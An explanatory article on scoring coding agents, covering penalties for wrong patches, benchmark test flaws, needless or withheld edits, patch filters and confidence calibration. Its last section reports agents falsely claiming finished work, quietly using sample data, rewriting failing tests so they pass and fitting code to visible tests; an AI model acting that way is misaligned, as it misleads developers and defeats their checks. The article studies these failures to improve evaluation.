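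Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 50% means deducting 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% means deducting 3, and 90% means deducting 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

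Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty, and that established benchmarks such as SWE-bench should use it. If the penalty were hidden, a model that often abstains would score better at some penalty values, and one that usually guesses would score better at others. When the penalty is stated, the same model can guess if wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain if the penalty is high.

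Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a stated penalty for wrong answers. They also tested a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the precaution lowered every model's score, with GPT-5's falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1, the precaution raised every score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. A company that chose by accuracy would therefore reject a precaution that it would adopt if it used the penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

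Stating the penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the penalty rose, so the weak response to the threshold may be mostly a limitation of small models. As with Chow's rule, a model also has to know its own chance of being right, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that stating a penalty doesn't ensure this.

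### How large should the penalty be?

The cost model suggests a natural size for the penalty. Let k be the number of points deducted for a wrong answer when a right one earns 1 point. To make points proportional to minutes, k should be

(extra minutes a wrong answer takes compared with declining) / (minutes a right answer saves compared with declining)

The table applies this to the earlier example of a task that takes an hour by hand and an answer that takes 10 minutes to check.

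| What happens to errors | A wrong answer adds | A right answer saves | k | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer catches them all | 30 min | 50 min | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| One in five gets through and takes 4 hours | 62 min | 50 min | 1.24 | 55% |
| One in five gets through and takes 40 hours | 494 min | 50 min | 9.9 | 91% |

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and a refusal scores zero, then answering breaks even at an accuracy of k/(1 + k). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses the same relation between penalty and threshold. An ordinary benchmark sets k to zero, which would be right only if a wrong answer took no more of the developer's time than a refusal.

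### Four coding agents with a penalty added

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and reported how often they submitted a patch and how often the patch passed. These figures are enough to rescore the models. The last three columns give the points per 100 runs when each wrong patch loses k points.

| Model | Submitted | Resolved | Wrong patches | k = 0.6 | k = 1.25 | k = 3 |
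|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 32% | 46 | 25 | −31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 20% | 38 | 25 | −10 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 56% | 10 | −26 | −124 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 81% | −31 | −83 | −225 |

Claude leads when k is below 1.25, and Gemini leads when it is higher. The less rounded rates in Mehta's appendix put the switch at about 1.3. In the example where one error in five gets through, k is 1.24, so a team in that position would have almost no reason to prefer one model over the other. At k = 3, all four models score below zero, and an agent that never submitted anything would rank first.

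The switching point is very uncertain because Gemini's resolve rate has a 95% interval of 42% to 56%. If everything else stayed the same, the switch would come at a k of about 5.6 at the bottom of that interval and about 0.5 at the top. Fifty tasks are too few for a particular team to decide which of the two to use.

A penalty also does not change the order of Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, because all three nearly always submit an answer. If agents never decline, the one with the most right answers also has the fewest wrong ones, so it ranks first at any value of k. A penalty can reorder a leaderboard only if some agents decline more often than others.

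The 30% of runs in which Gemini submitted no patch are not evidence of good judgment. On five tasks, it never submitted anything. A simple detector found command loops on all five, and on four of them the runs came close to the limit of 250 steps. On one task from the plotting library matplotlib, Gemini spent all five runs repeating the same search commands without editing a file. Mehta calls this an honest failure, and it does spare the developer a bad patch. But the developer has to wait for up to 250 steps, whereas an agent that chose to decline could do so early. Gemini's runs were also the most expensive, averaging $3.56 each, compared with $0.62 for GPT-5.

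Newer models have replaced all four, so the percentages are mainly useful for showing how much a penalty can change.

### The same wrong patch five times

Mehta calls a task a "silent semantic failure" when an agent submits a patch in all five runs and none of the patches passes. This happened on 33 of the 50 tasks with Llama, 19 with GPT-5, 7 with Claude and 4 with Gemini. These tasks account for 80% of Llama's failed runs, 68% of GPT-5's (95 of 139), 40% of Claude's and 16% of Gemini's.

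One of these tasks comes from the astronomy library Astropy, which was silently converting a certain kind of array when a user added it to a table. The fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 misread the issue in the same way but took only seven steps.

On these tasks, a developer who gets similar patches from several runs of an agent may wrongly take the agreement as a sign that the patches are right. Mehta found that the wrong patches for a task resembled each other far more than patches for unrelated tasks did. This is limited evidence of a shared mistake, since two patches for the same bug will usually mention the same files and variables even if they go wrong in different ways. But the same misreading did occur five times in the Astropy runs. Telling GPT-5 to explain the bug before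 editing, or to write a failing test first, changed its resolve rate by no more than two percentage points.

### When the tests reject a correct patch

All of this assumes that a patch is wrong if it fails the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. The audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 tasks have flaws.

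The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. One task requires a tool to read Python type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description didn't specify. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

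Penalizing wrong answers would make these flaws more harmful. Under ordinary grading, an agent that writes a correct patch for a flawed task loses the point it deserved. With a penalty of k = 3, it would lose that point and three more, so agents would learn from flawed tests to decline tasks they can do.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the original fixes. With some prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the lines the developers had removed to fix the Astropy bug, including the comment above them. A model can produce a memorized fix without interpreting the issue, so its score is weak evidence of how often it would misinterpret a new one.

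OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers chose tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the figure from OpenAI's automated review was 4.1%.

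The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from weak tests, reproduced memorized fixes or guessed what the tests required. At least when weak tests miss an error, the benchmark gives the wrong answer full marks.

### When maintainers reject a patch that passes

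In March 2026, METR published a study of how often this matters in practice. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written patches as if they were real pull requests. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The main analysis covered patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

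The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and they weren't told which patches were AI-written. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones, so METR divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68 to allow for strictness and inconsistency. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests still wouldn't have been merged. The models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower on average when based on the maintainers' decisions than when based on the tests.

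Maintainers rejected half of the passing patches, for three main reasons. Some patches didn't solve the issue or had bugs, and some broke other code. Both are wrong answers that the tests missed. Others were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which a developer might fix in a few minutes, so the rate of confidently wrong answers among passing patches is below half. Newer Claude models had fewer serious faults, and many of the remaining rejections were about code quality.

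METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and some may have recognised the human patches. The study covers 95 issues from 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects, and none of the models is current.

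METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that most of the tasks it audited were flawed, because OpenAI checked whether a task's tests or description could make a good solution fail, while METR checked whether particular failed patches were good. METR's sample was small and not random. Together, the results suggest that most failing patches are wrong, but that failures on the hardest tasks are worth checking. All four models failed eight of Mehta's 50 tasks in every run. He attributes this to issues whose obvious reading suggests the wrong fix, but tests that enforce unstated requirements would produce the same pattern.

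The maintainers in METR's study recorded how long each review took (v in the cost model) and how long they would have needed to write a proper patch from scratch (B). These may be the study's most useful data on the cost of wrong answers, but METR's write-up gives no results for either and doesn't mention releasing the data. With both numbers, anyone could calculate v/B for each task. This is the lowest possible break-even accuracy, reached when reviewers catch every error and undoing one takes no time. For example, if a review took 10 minutes and writing the patch took 20, an agent would have to be right at least half the time to be worth using on that task.

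### Do better scores save people time?

Even a perfectly graded benchmark would measure only the model, while a developer's time also depends on how they use it. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how benchmark performance relates to developers' time. They gave 243 people, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks. Some worked without AI, and the others used one of seven models through either line completion or chat.

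Participants without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. Those using the weakest models, the small versions of Code Llama, took about 10 seconds longer. The larger Code Llama models saved people 64 seconds, GPT-3.5 saved 78 and GPT-4o saved 60, though only the GPT-3.5 saving was statistically significant. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people finished.

Benchmark scores predicted these time savings only roughly. Among the chat assistants, the larger Code Llama scored 19% higher than the smaller one on a standard coding benchmark, and people using it were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger Code Llama, but its users were only 8% faster, with an interval that included no gain. People with GPT-4o were no faster than people with GPT-3.5. AI seemed to save time on data manipulation, but people took 11% longer with it on algorithmic problems from the benchmark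 itself.

One possible explanation is that a better model's remaining errors are harder to notice, so its users lose more time to each one. But the study measured only net time, and the tasks were so short that reading a long reply could cancel out the time saved by a correct answer. The models are also several generations old. The results are a reason not to assume that a 10-point gain on a benchmark saves 10% more time, but they can't show how much time current agents save.

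### A benchmark that subtracts errors

Some benchmarks penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience*, from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and refusals leave it unchanged. A score of zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones, which corresponds to k = 1 and a threshold of 50%.

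When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 and also led on the software questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that the most accurate models, including GPT-5, ranked lower because they tended to guess. Claude Fable 5 reached 40 in June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and by September GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

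Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in September, with 67% of its answers right, but scored one point below Astra. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable was wrong about 24% of the time. Astra wasn't among the three most accurate entries, so it was right at most 65% of the time and wrong at most 21%. Astra's lead would grow with a larger penalty. At k = 3, where each wrong answer cancels three right ones, the same answers would give Fable about −5 and Astra at least 2. Either model might answer fewer questions, though, if told about the heavier penalty.

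The results also show how a measure based only on errors can mislead. Artificial Analysis publishes a separate hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the best rate in September, at 1%, because it declined almost every question it didn't answer correctly. A model could do just as well by declining every question, so a useful score has to reward correct answers as well as penalise wrong ones.

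AA-Omniscience counts towards the company's overall ranking of models, so it avoids the neglect that Kalai and colleagues describe for separate hallucination tests. But its software questions test a model's recall, so the results can't show how often a coding agent submits a bad patch. An agent can search the codebase for a function name it can't recall, and it can misread an issue even if it recalls every name.

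### The case for plain accuracy

A resolve rate is easy to understand and compare with last year's. It also doesn't require anyone to decide how bad an error is, which would be hard to defend because k ranged from 0.6 to 9.9 in the earlier example even though the task and the assistant stayed the same. A student writing a throwaway script and an engineer changing a payment service would want very different penalties, so using k = 3 for everyone on a leaderboard would suit neither.

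Kalai and colleagues accept that matching the penalty to real harm is impractical, but argue that an arbitrary confidence threshold is still fair if the instructions state it, because a good model can adapt to any threshold. This works as a test of whether models can adjust their caution, but less well as a guide to everyday use because, as Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge, people rarely include a threshold in their requests. A developer who types "fix this bug" hasn't told the agent how much harm a bad fix would do, so the agent has to work that out from the project.

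Giving every failed patch the same penalty would be crude, because some are nearly right and others may delete data. It would also discourage agents from submitting useful drafts. A benchmark could let agents mark a patch as incomplete, but its makers would then have to decide how many points a draft is worth.

Even as agents improve, differences in how they fail can easily outweigh small differences in accuracy at the top of a leaderboard. Suppose one agent resolves 95% of tasks and submits wrong patches for the other 5%, while another resolves 93% and declines the other 7%. The first agent has the better total only if k is below 0.4, and k was already 0.6 in the earlier example, when the developer caught every error.

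A benchmark could avoid choosing a penalty by publishing three percentages for each agent: tasks resolved, wrong patches and tasks declined. A team could then apply its own k, as in the table of Mehta's results. The benchmark would have to give agents an explicit way to decline and count those cases separately from crashes, loops and runs that reached the step limit. Reporting how long each agent took to decline would also help. The leaderboard would still need a default order, and if it sorted agents by tasks resolved, AI companies would still have the same reason to prefer agents that guess.

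## Can coding assistants tell when to decline?

The earlier example with easy and hard tasks showed that declining saves time only if the assistant declines the right tasks. The assistant can err by acting when it should have declined or by declining when it could have helped. A change that prevents one kind of error can still lose time if it causes enough of the other.

### Bugs that someone has already fixed

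*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents leave working code alone. The researchers took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the developers' own fix before giving the agent the bug report. The correct response is to change nothing except, at most, tests, comments and documentation. The same situation arises in real projects when a report is out of date or a colleague has already fixed the bug in another pull request.

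The researchers tested agents built on five models. The agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they could run the code and read the project's history, where the fix was the latest commit.

For two of the models, the researchers also varied the instructions. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
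| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling agents to reproduce the bug didn't help unless the instruction also gave them permission to stop. An AI judge's labels for Sonnet's runs show why. With the third instruction, Sonnet acknowledged in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already fixed, but it left the code alone in only 65.5%. So in at least 14% of runs, it edited the code despite acknowledging the fix. With the fourth instruction, the two figures were nearly equal, at 81.0% and 80.5%. These shares are approximate because the judge missed about a quarter of the behaviours that people had labelled.

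A needless edit isn't necessarily harmful. Among the runs in which Sonnet received only the bug report and made needless edits, 47% included an edit that didn't change the program's behavior. Most also included a fix for a similar problem that nobody had reported, which might occasionally be useful. But the developer still has to review the patch, and it saves no time on the reported bug, which no longer exists. If 20 of every 100 reports are out of date and a review takes 10 minutes, the fourth instruction would, at Sonnet's rates, reduce the time spent on needless patches from 70 to 39 minutes per 100 reports. That is a small saving for most teams, but the instruction takes only a few lines to write.

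### Bugs that someone has half fixed

The same instruction made agents worse at a different task. Gloaguen and colleagues applied a failed patch from a weaker model in each of 150 tasks, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly made no edit on 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini on 77.3%. Adding the fourth instruction raised the rates to 81.3% and 93.6%.

Given only the report, neither model was more likely to edit code that still had the bug after an attempted fix than code that had been fully fixed, though the two sets of tasks weren't identical. Sonnet edited 29% of the programs that still had the bug and 35% of those that needed no change. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 22.7% and 39.5%. The instruction made both models edit less often in both situations, but that doesn't mean it made them better at telling the two apart. On bugs that nobody had tried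 to fix, both models solved at least as many tasks with the instruction as without it. The difficulty seems to lie in judging whether an existing fix is good enough.

With the instruction, Sonnet produced about 3 fewer correct fixes and about 8 fewer wrong patches for every 100 half-fixed bugs. The difference in correct fixes is within the margin of error. In the cost model, the extra caution looks like a gain if a wrong patch wastes more than about a third of the time a correct one saves.

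But the instruction tells the agent to report that the bug is gone. A developer who believes this may close the report while users are still running into the bug. Declining does little harm because the developer knows the work still needs doing. An agent that reports a half-fixed bug as fixed, without editing the code, has given a confidently wrong answer. FixedBench counts only edits, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

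### Is action bias a product of training?

Gloaguen and colleagues, like Mehta, call the tendency to make needless edits action bias. They suggest that it comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. If nearly every training task contains a real bug, leaving the code alone almost never earns a reward, so the model learns to edit. Benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong create a similar incentive to guess.

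The effect of the wording supports this account, as does the lack of a clear effect from more reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at its lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at its highest, a difference smaller than the margin of error. In the main experiment, also run at the highest effort, the rate was 60.5%. If the agents hadn't thought long enough, more reasoning should have helped more.

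The evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't train any models. An agent that receives only a bug report might reasonably conclude that someone wants a change. Action bias also doesn't explain why the agents left most half-fixed bugs alone. They may have taken a recent commit that mentioned the problem as proof that it was solved. A direct test would train two copies of a model, only one of them on tasks that include out-of-date reports and half-fixed bugs, and compare when each copy edits the code.

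### Filtering tickets and patches

A company can use one model to reject unclear tickets before the agent starts and another to reject bad patches before a developer sees them, rather than relying on the agent itself to decline. In *Is Your Automated Software Engineer Trustworthy?*, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) call these filters "bouncers" and introduce BouncerBench, a benchmark for them.

The ticket test uses 1,699 real issues, 650 of which human annotators judged too vague. The best model, o4-mini, rejected 27% of the vague tickets and 5% of the clear ones. The patch test uses 642 AI-written patches, of which 63% are wrong. o4-mini rejected 46% of the wrong patches and 13% of the right ones when it could read only the ticket and the patch. An agent that used the same model and could also read the codebase rejected 61% of the wrong patches and 17% of the right ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which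 ran without its reasoning mode, rejected 8% of the wrong patches.

Mathews and Nagappan then applied both filters to 642 tickets, each with one patch. Developers would have seen only 333 of the patches, and the share of wrong ones would have fallen from 63.1% to 42.6%. The filters removed 263 wrong patches, but also 46 of the 237 correct ones (19.4%). At those rates, filtering would save time overall as long as a wrong patch wastes more than about 17% of the time a correct one saves. In the mildest version of the earlier one-hour example, a wrong answer wasted 60% of the time a right one saved.

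Most of that benefit came from checking patches. The ticket filter rejected 20 vague tickets but also 22 clear ones.

Filtering helps less when the agent is better, because there are fewer wrong patches to remove. For Amazon Q's agent, the filters raised the share of correct patches from 50.7% to 61.3% but discarded 11.3% of the correct ones. For another agent, OpenHands, the share rose from 50.5% to 60.7%, but the filters discarded 30.4% of the correct patches, possibly because its patches were very long. Filtering OpenHands's patches is worthwhile only if a wrong patch loses more than about 57% of what a correct one saves, which is barely true in the mildest example.

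### Google's two filters

In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested a similar pair of filters on Google's code. Their agent made 20 attempts at each of 174 human-reported bugs, and an attempt counted as correct if it passed a test the agent hadn't seen.

The first filter uses only the bug report to estimate the agent's chance of success. If it is below 50%, the agent doesn't try. The second filter checks the finished patch. It runs the build and the existing tests, has a model describe what a correct fix should do, and then uses a model to judge the patch against that description. The company can set the minimum score a patch needs to reach a developer.

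The table shows what a developer would see with one patch per bug. The last two columns are rough counts calculated from the published success rates.

| Filters | Bugs left | Success rate | Right | Wrong or no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | 154 |
| Bug filter only | 39 | 21% | 8 | 31 |
| Both, lenient | 33 | 29% | 10 | 23 |
| Both, stricter | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| Both, strictest | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

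In the earlier one-hour example, the break-even accuracy was 37.5% if the developer caught every error and 55% if the developer missed one in five. Only the strictest setting reaches the lower figure, and none reaches the higher one. A team matching that example would do better to show developers patches for 12 bugs than for 174, even though it would lose two-thirds of the correct patches.

Both filters discard a lot of good work. The agent fixed about 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts at each, and the bug filter kept only about 17 of those. The reports it accepted were longer and named more pieces of code, so the filter may partly be measuring how much the reporter wrote. The patch filter shows a given correct patch to the developer 54% of the time at the lenient setting, 36% at the stricter one and 16% at the strictest. The strictest setting is usable only because the agent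 makes many attempts at each bug, which gives a good patch several chances to get through.

Some errors pass the filter because it makes the same mistake as the agent. In one report, numbers were supposed to appear without decimals only in certain cases, but the agent changed a setting that removed decimals everywhere. The model's description of a correct fix also left out this restriction, so the filter approved the patch.

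The filters also helped less with bugs that came with a test to reproduce them. For 50 such bugs, half of the patches that passed the test were acceptable, and the best filter raised that to 65%. If a developer instead looked at four patches that had passed the test, at least one was acceptable 74% of the time. The developer might have to review all four, so the better choice depends on how long each review takes.

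Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may judge patches better. But a better agent also leaves fewer errors to catch, so the benefit could grow or shrink.

### Does stated confidence predict correctness?

A developer could ask the assistant how sure it is instead of using a separate filter. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. As *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) defines it, answers given with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time.

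To decide which tasks to decline, a coding assistant needs confidence estimates that are higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. A model that solves 35% of its tasks and gives 35% as its confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone choose between tasks. Researchers measure how well estimates separate right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

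In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both properties on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. For each task, one agent wrote a patch and another agent using the same model estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after reading the patch | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after reading the patch | AUROC after looking for bugs |
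|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and reading the finished patch didn't make their estimates more informative. They ranked tasks slightly better before anyone had written a patch, but the differences are too small to be sure. A plausible patch may mislead a model much as it misleads a developer.

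Flawed tests can't account for all of the overconfidence. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Even if the tests had wrongly rejected a correct patch on every broken task, the true success rates would be at most about 65%, 52% and 57%. Those are still below the average estimates, though only slightly for Claude.

Asking the second agent to look for bugs instead of judging correctness lowered its confidence in the patches. In one case, a patch added a book identifier to a search but not to the code that prepares the results. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being right, while the one looking for bugs found the gap and gave it 25%. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on failed patches than on successful ones. For GPT, it fell by about the same amount on both, so the estimates became more realistic but no more useful for choosing between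 patches. A simple statistical correction improved GPT's calibration even more, but that kind of correction can't improve the ranking of patches.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model tested overestimated its success rate on 1,140 short Python tasks, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

### Learning from past mistakes

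*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models ranked successes above failures more reliably than Kaddour and colleagues found. On SWE-bench Verified, the confidence that four models stated after finishing a task had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.83. The reason for the gap is unclear because the two studies used different benchmarks and models, and in Zhang and Zhu's study each model rated its own run instead of reviewing a patch afresh.

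The researchers then gave each model a record of its earlier work. For each new task, they found 50 similar past tasks on which the model had given similar confidence, and calculated how often it was right. They also showed the model those cases, had it revise its estimate, and averaged the revised estimate with the calculated success rate. If a model gives 90% confidence on a kind of task it gets right 60% of the time, the record lowers the estimate.

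This raised the AUROC on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 0.59–0.79 to 0.83–0.89. The gains on SWE-bench Verified were smaller, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely improved there (0.794 to 0.796).

Withholding the least confident tenth of Sonnet's LiveCodeBench answers raised the share of right answers among the rest by 5.4 points, from about 85% to 90%. For every 100 answers, that removes about 6.4 wrong ones and 3.6 right ones. About 36% of the withheld answers were therefore right, just below the 37.5% break-even accuracy in the example where the developer catches every error. Withholding them would save almost nothing in that example, but a good deal more if the developer missed one error in five.

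The method needs someone other than the model to grade its past work. When the models graded themselves, the record was worse than having no grades, because the grades were wrong in exactly the cases where the model was confidently wrong. A company that built its record from merged pull requests could have a similar problem, since a missed error would count as a success until someone found it.

A model that is well calibrated on whether code passes its tests may still be poorly calibrated on whether the code is safe. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* notes that most earlier work didn't examine security.

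### Warnings instead of refusals

Besides answering or declining, an assistant can show its code and mark the parts most likely to be wrong. The developer keeps a useful draft and can focus on checking those parts. Editors that hide unpromising suggestions don't offer this option.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested highlights that warn programmers of possible errors in AI-written code. Thirty programmers each corrected three faulty pieces of code, with up to 10 minutes for each. One piece had no highlights. In another, the highlights marked words and symbols to which the AI model had given a low probability when it wrote them. In the third, they marked the parts that other programmers had most often needed to change.

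| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |

Highlighting the code that was likely to need editing made people significantly faster than highlighting by generation probability, but only marginally faster than no highlights (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed weren't statistically significant. The time limit probably hid part of the effect on speed, because many people reached it.

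Generation probability fails as a warning because it measures how many ways there were to continue, not whether the chosen way works. A new variable could have dozens of sensible names, each with a low probability, so an editor that highlights low-probability code will flag a good name. A model can also give a high probability to a wrong value. In one task, the only thing that needed highlighting was an extra "0" in the output, but the probability-based highlights marked ordinary words such as "if" and "return".

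To create the more useful highlights, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the same AI code and recorded what they changed. Real tools lack this information, so the experiment shows that good warnings can help, but not that a tool can produce them for new code. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) addresses that problem by training on repairs to model-written code and estimating how likely each part is to need changing.

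Warnings can also make people less careful about the rest of the code. In the task with the extra "0", deleting it was enough to pass the tests but left a rare case broken. Some participants in every group submitted code with this mistake. They took 6.8 minutes on average with the better highlights and 7.5 minutes without highlights. Only eight people across the three groups made the mistake, so the result is a reason to test for the problem but doesn't show how large it is.

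### When the agent leaves something out

When an agent makes an honest mistake, nothing in its record of its work shows that the answer is wrong. Agents can also mislead developers about things their records do show.

*AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building other agents. It found that the coding agents repeatedly claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted this.

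Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a shop's prices from a spreadsheet. The agent can't find the spreadsheet, so it uses sample prices and reports that it has finished, which is a confidently wrong answer. If it had said the spreadsheet was missing, that would have been close to a refusal, but the developer could have supplied the file in a minute.

When an agent's final report omits information the developer needs, better calibration wouldn't solve the problem, because that information is already in the agent's record. This should make omissions easier to correct than honest mistakes. For example, a separate program could compare the report with the record.

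Cheating is a separate problem, in which the agent gets a task counted as finished by a method the developer wouldn't accept, such as rewriting a failing test to make it pass. The original test may still catch an honest mistake, but once the agent has rewritten it, the developer sees the same passing result as for correct code.

An agent can also pass tests it shouldn't by fitting its code to the examples it can see, another recurring failure in *AgentSWE*. The code may then fail on cases the agent hasn't seen, even if the agent wasn't cheating. A team can guard against both problems by keeping some tests where the agent can't read or change them.
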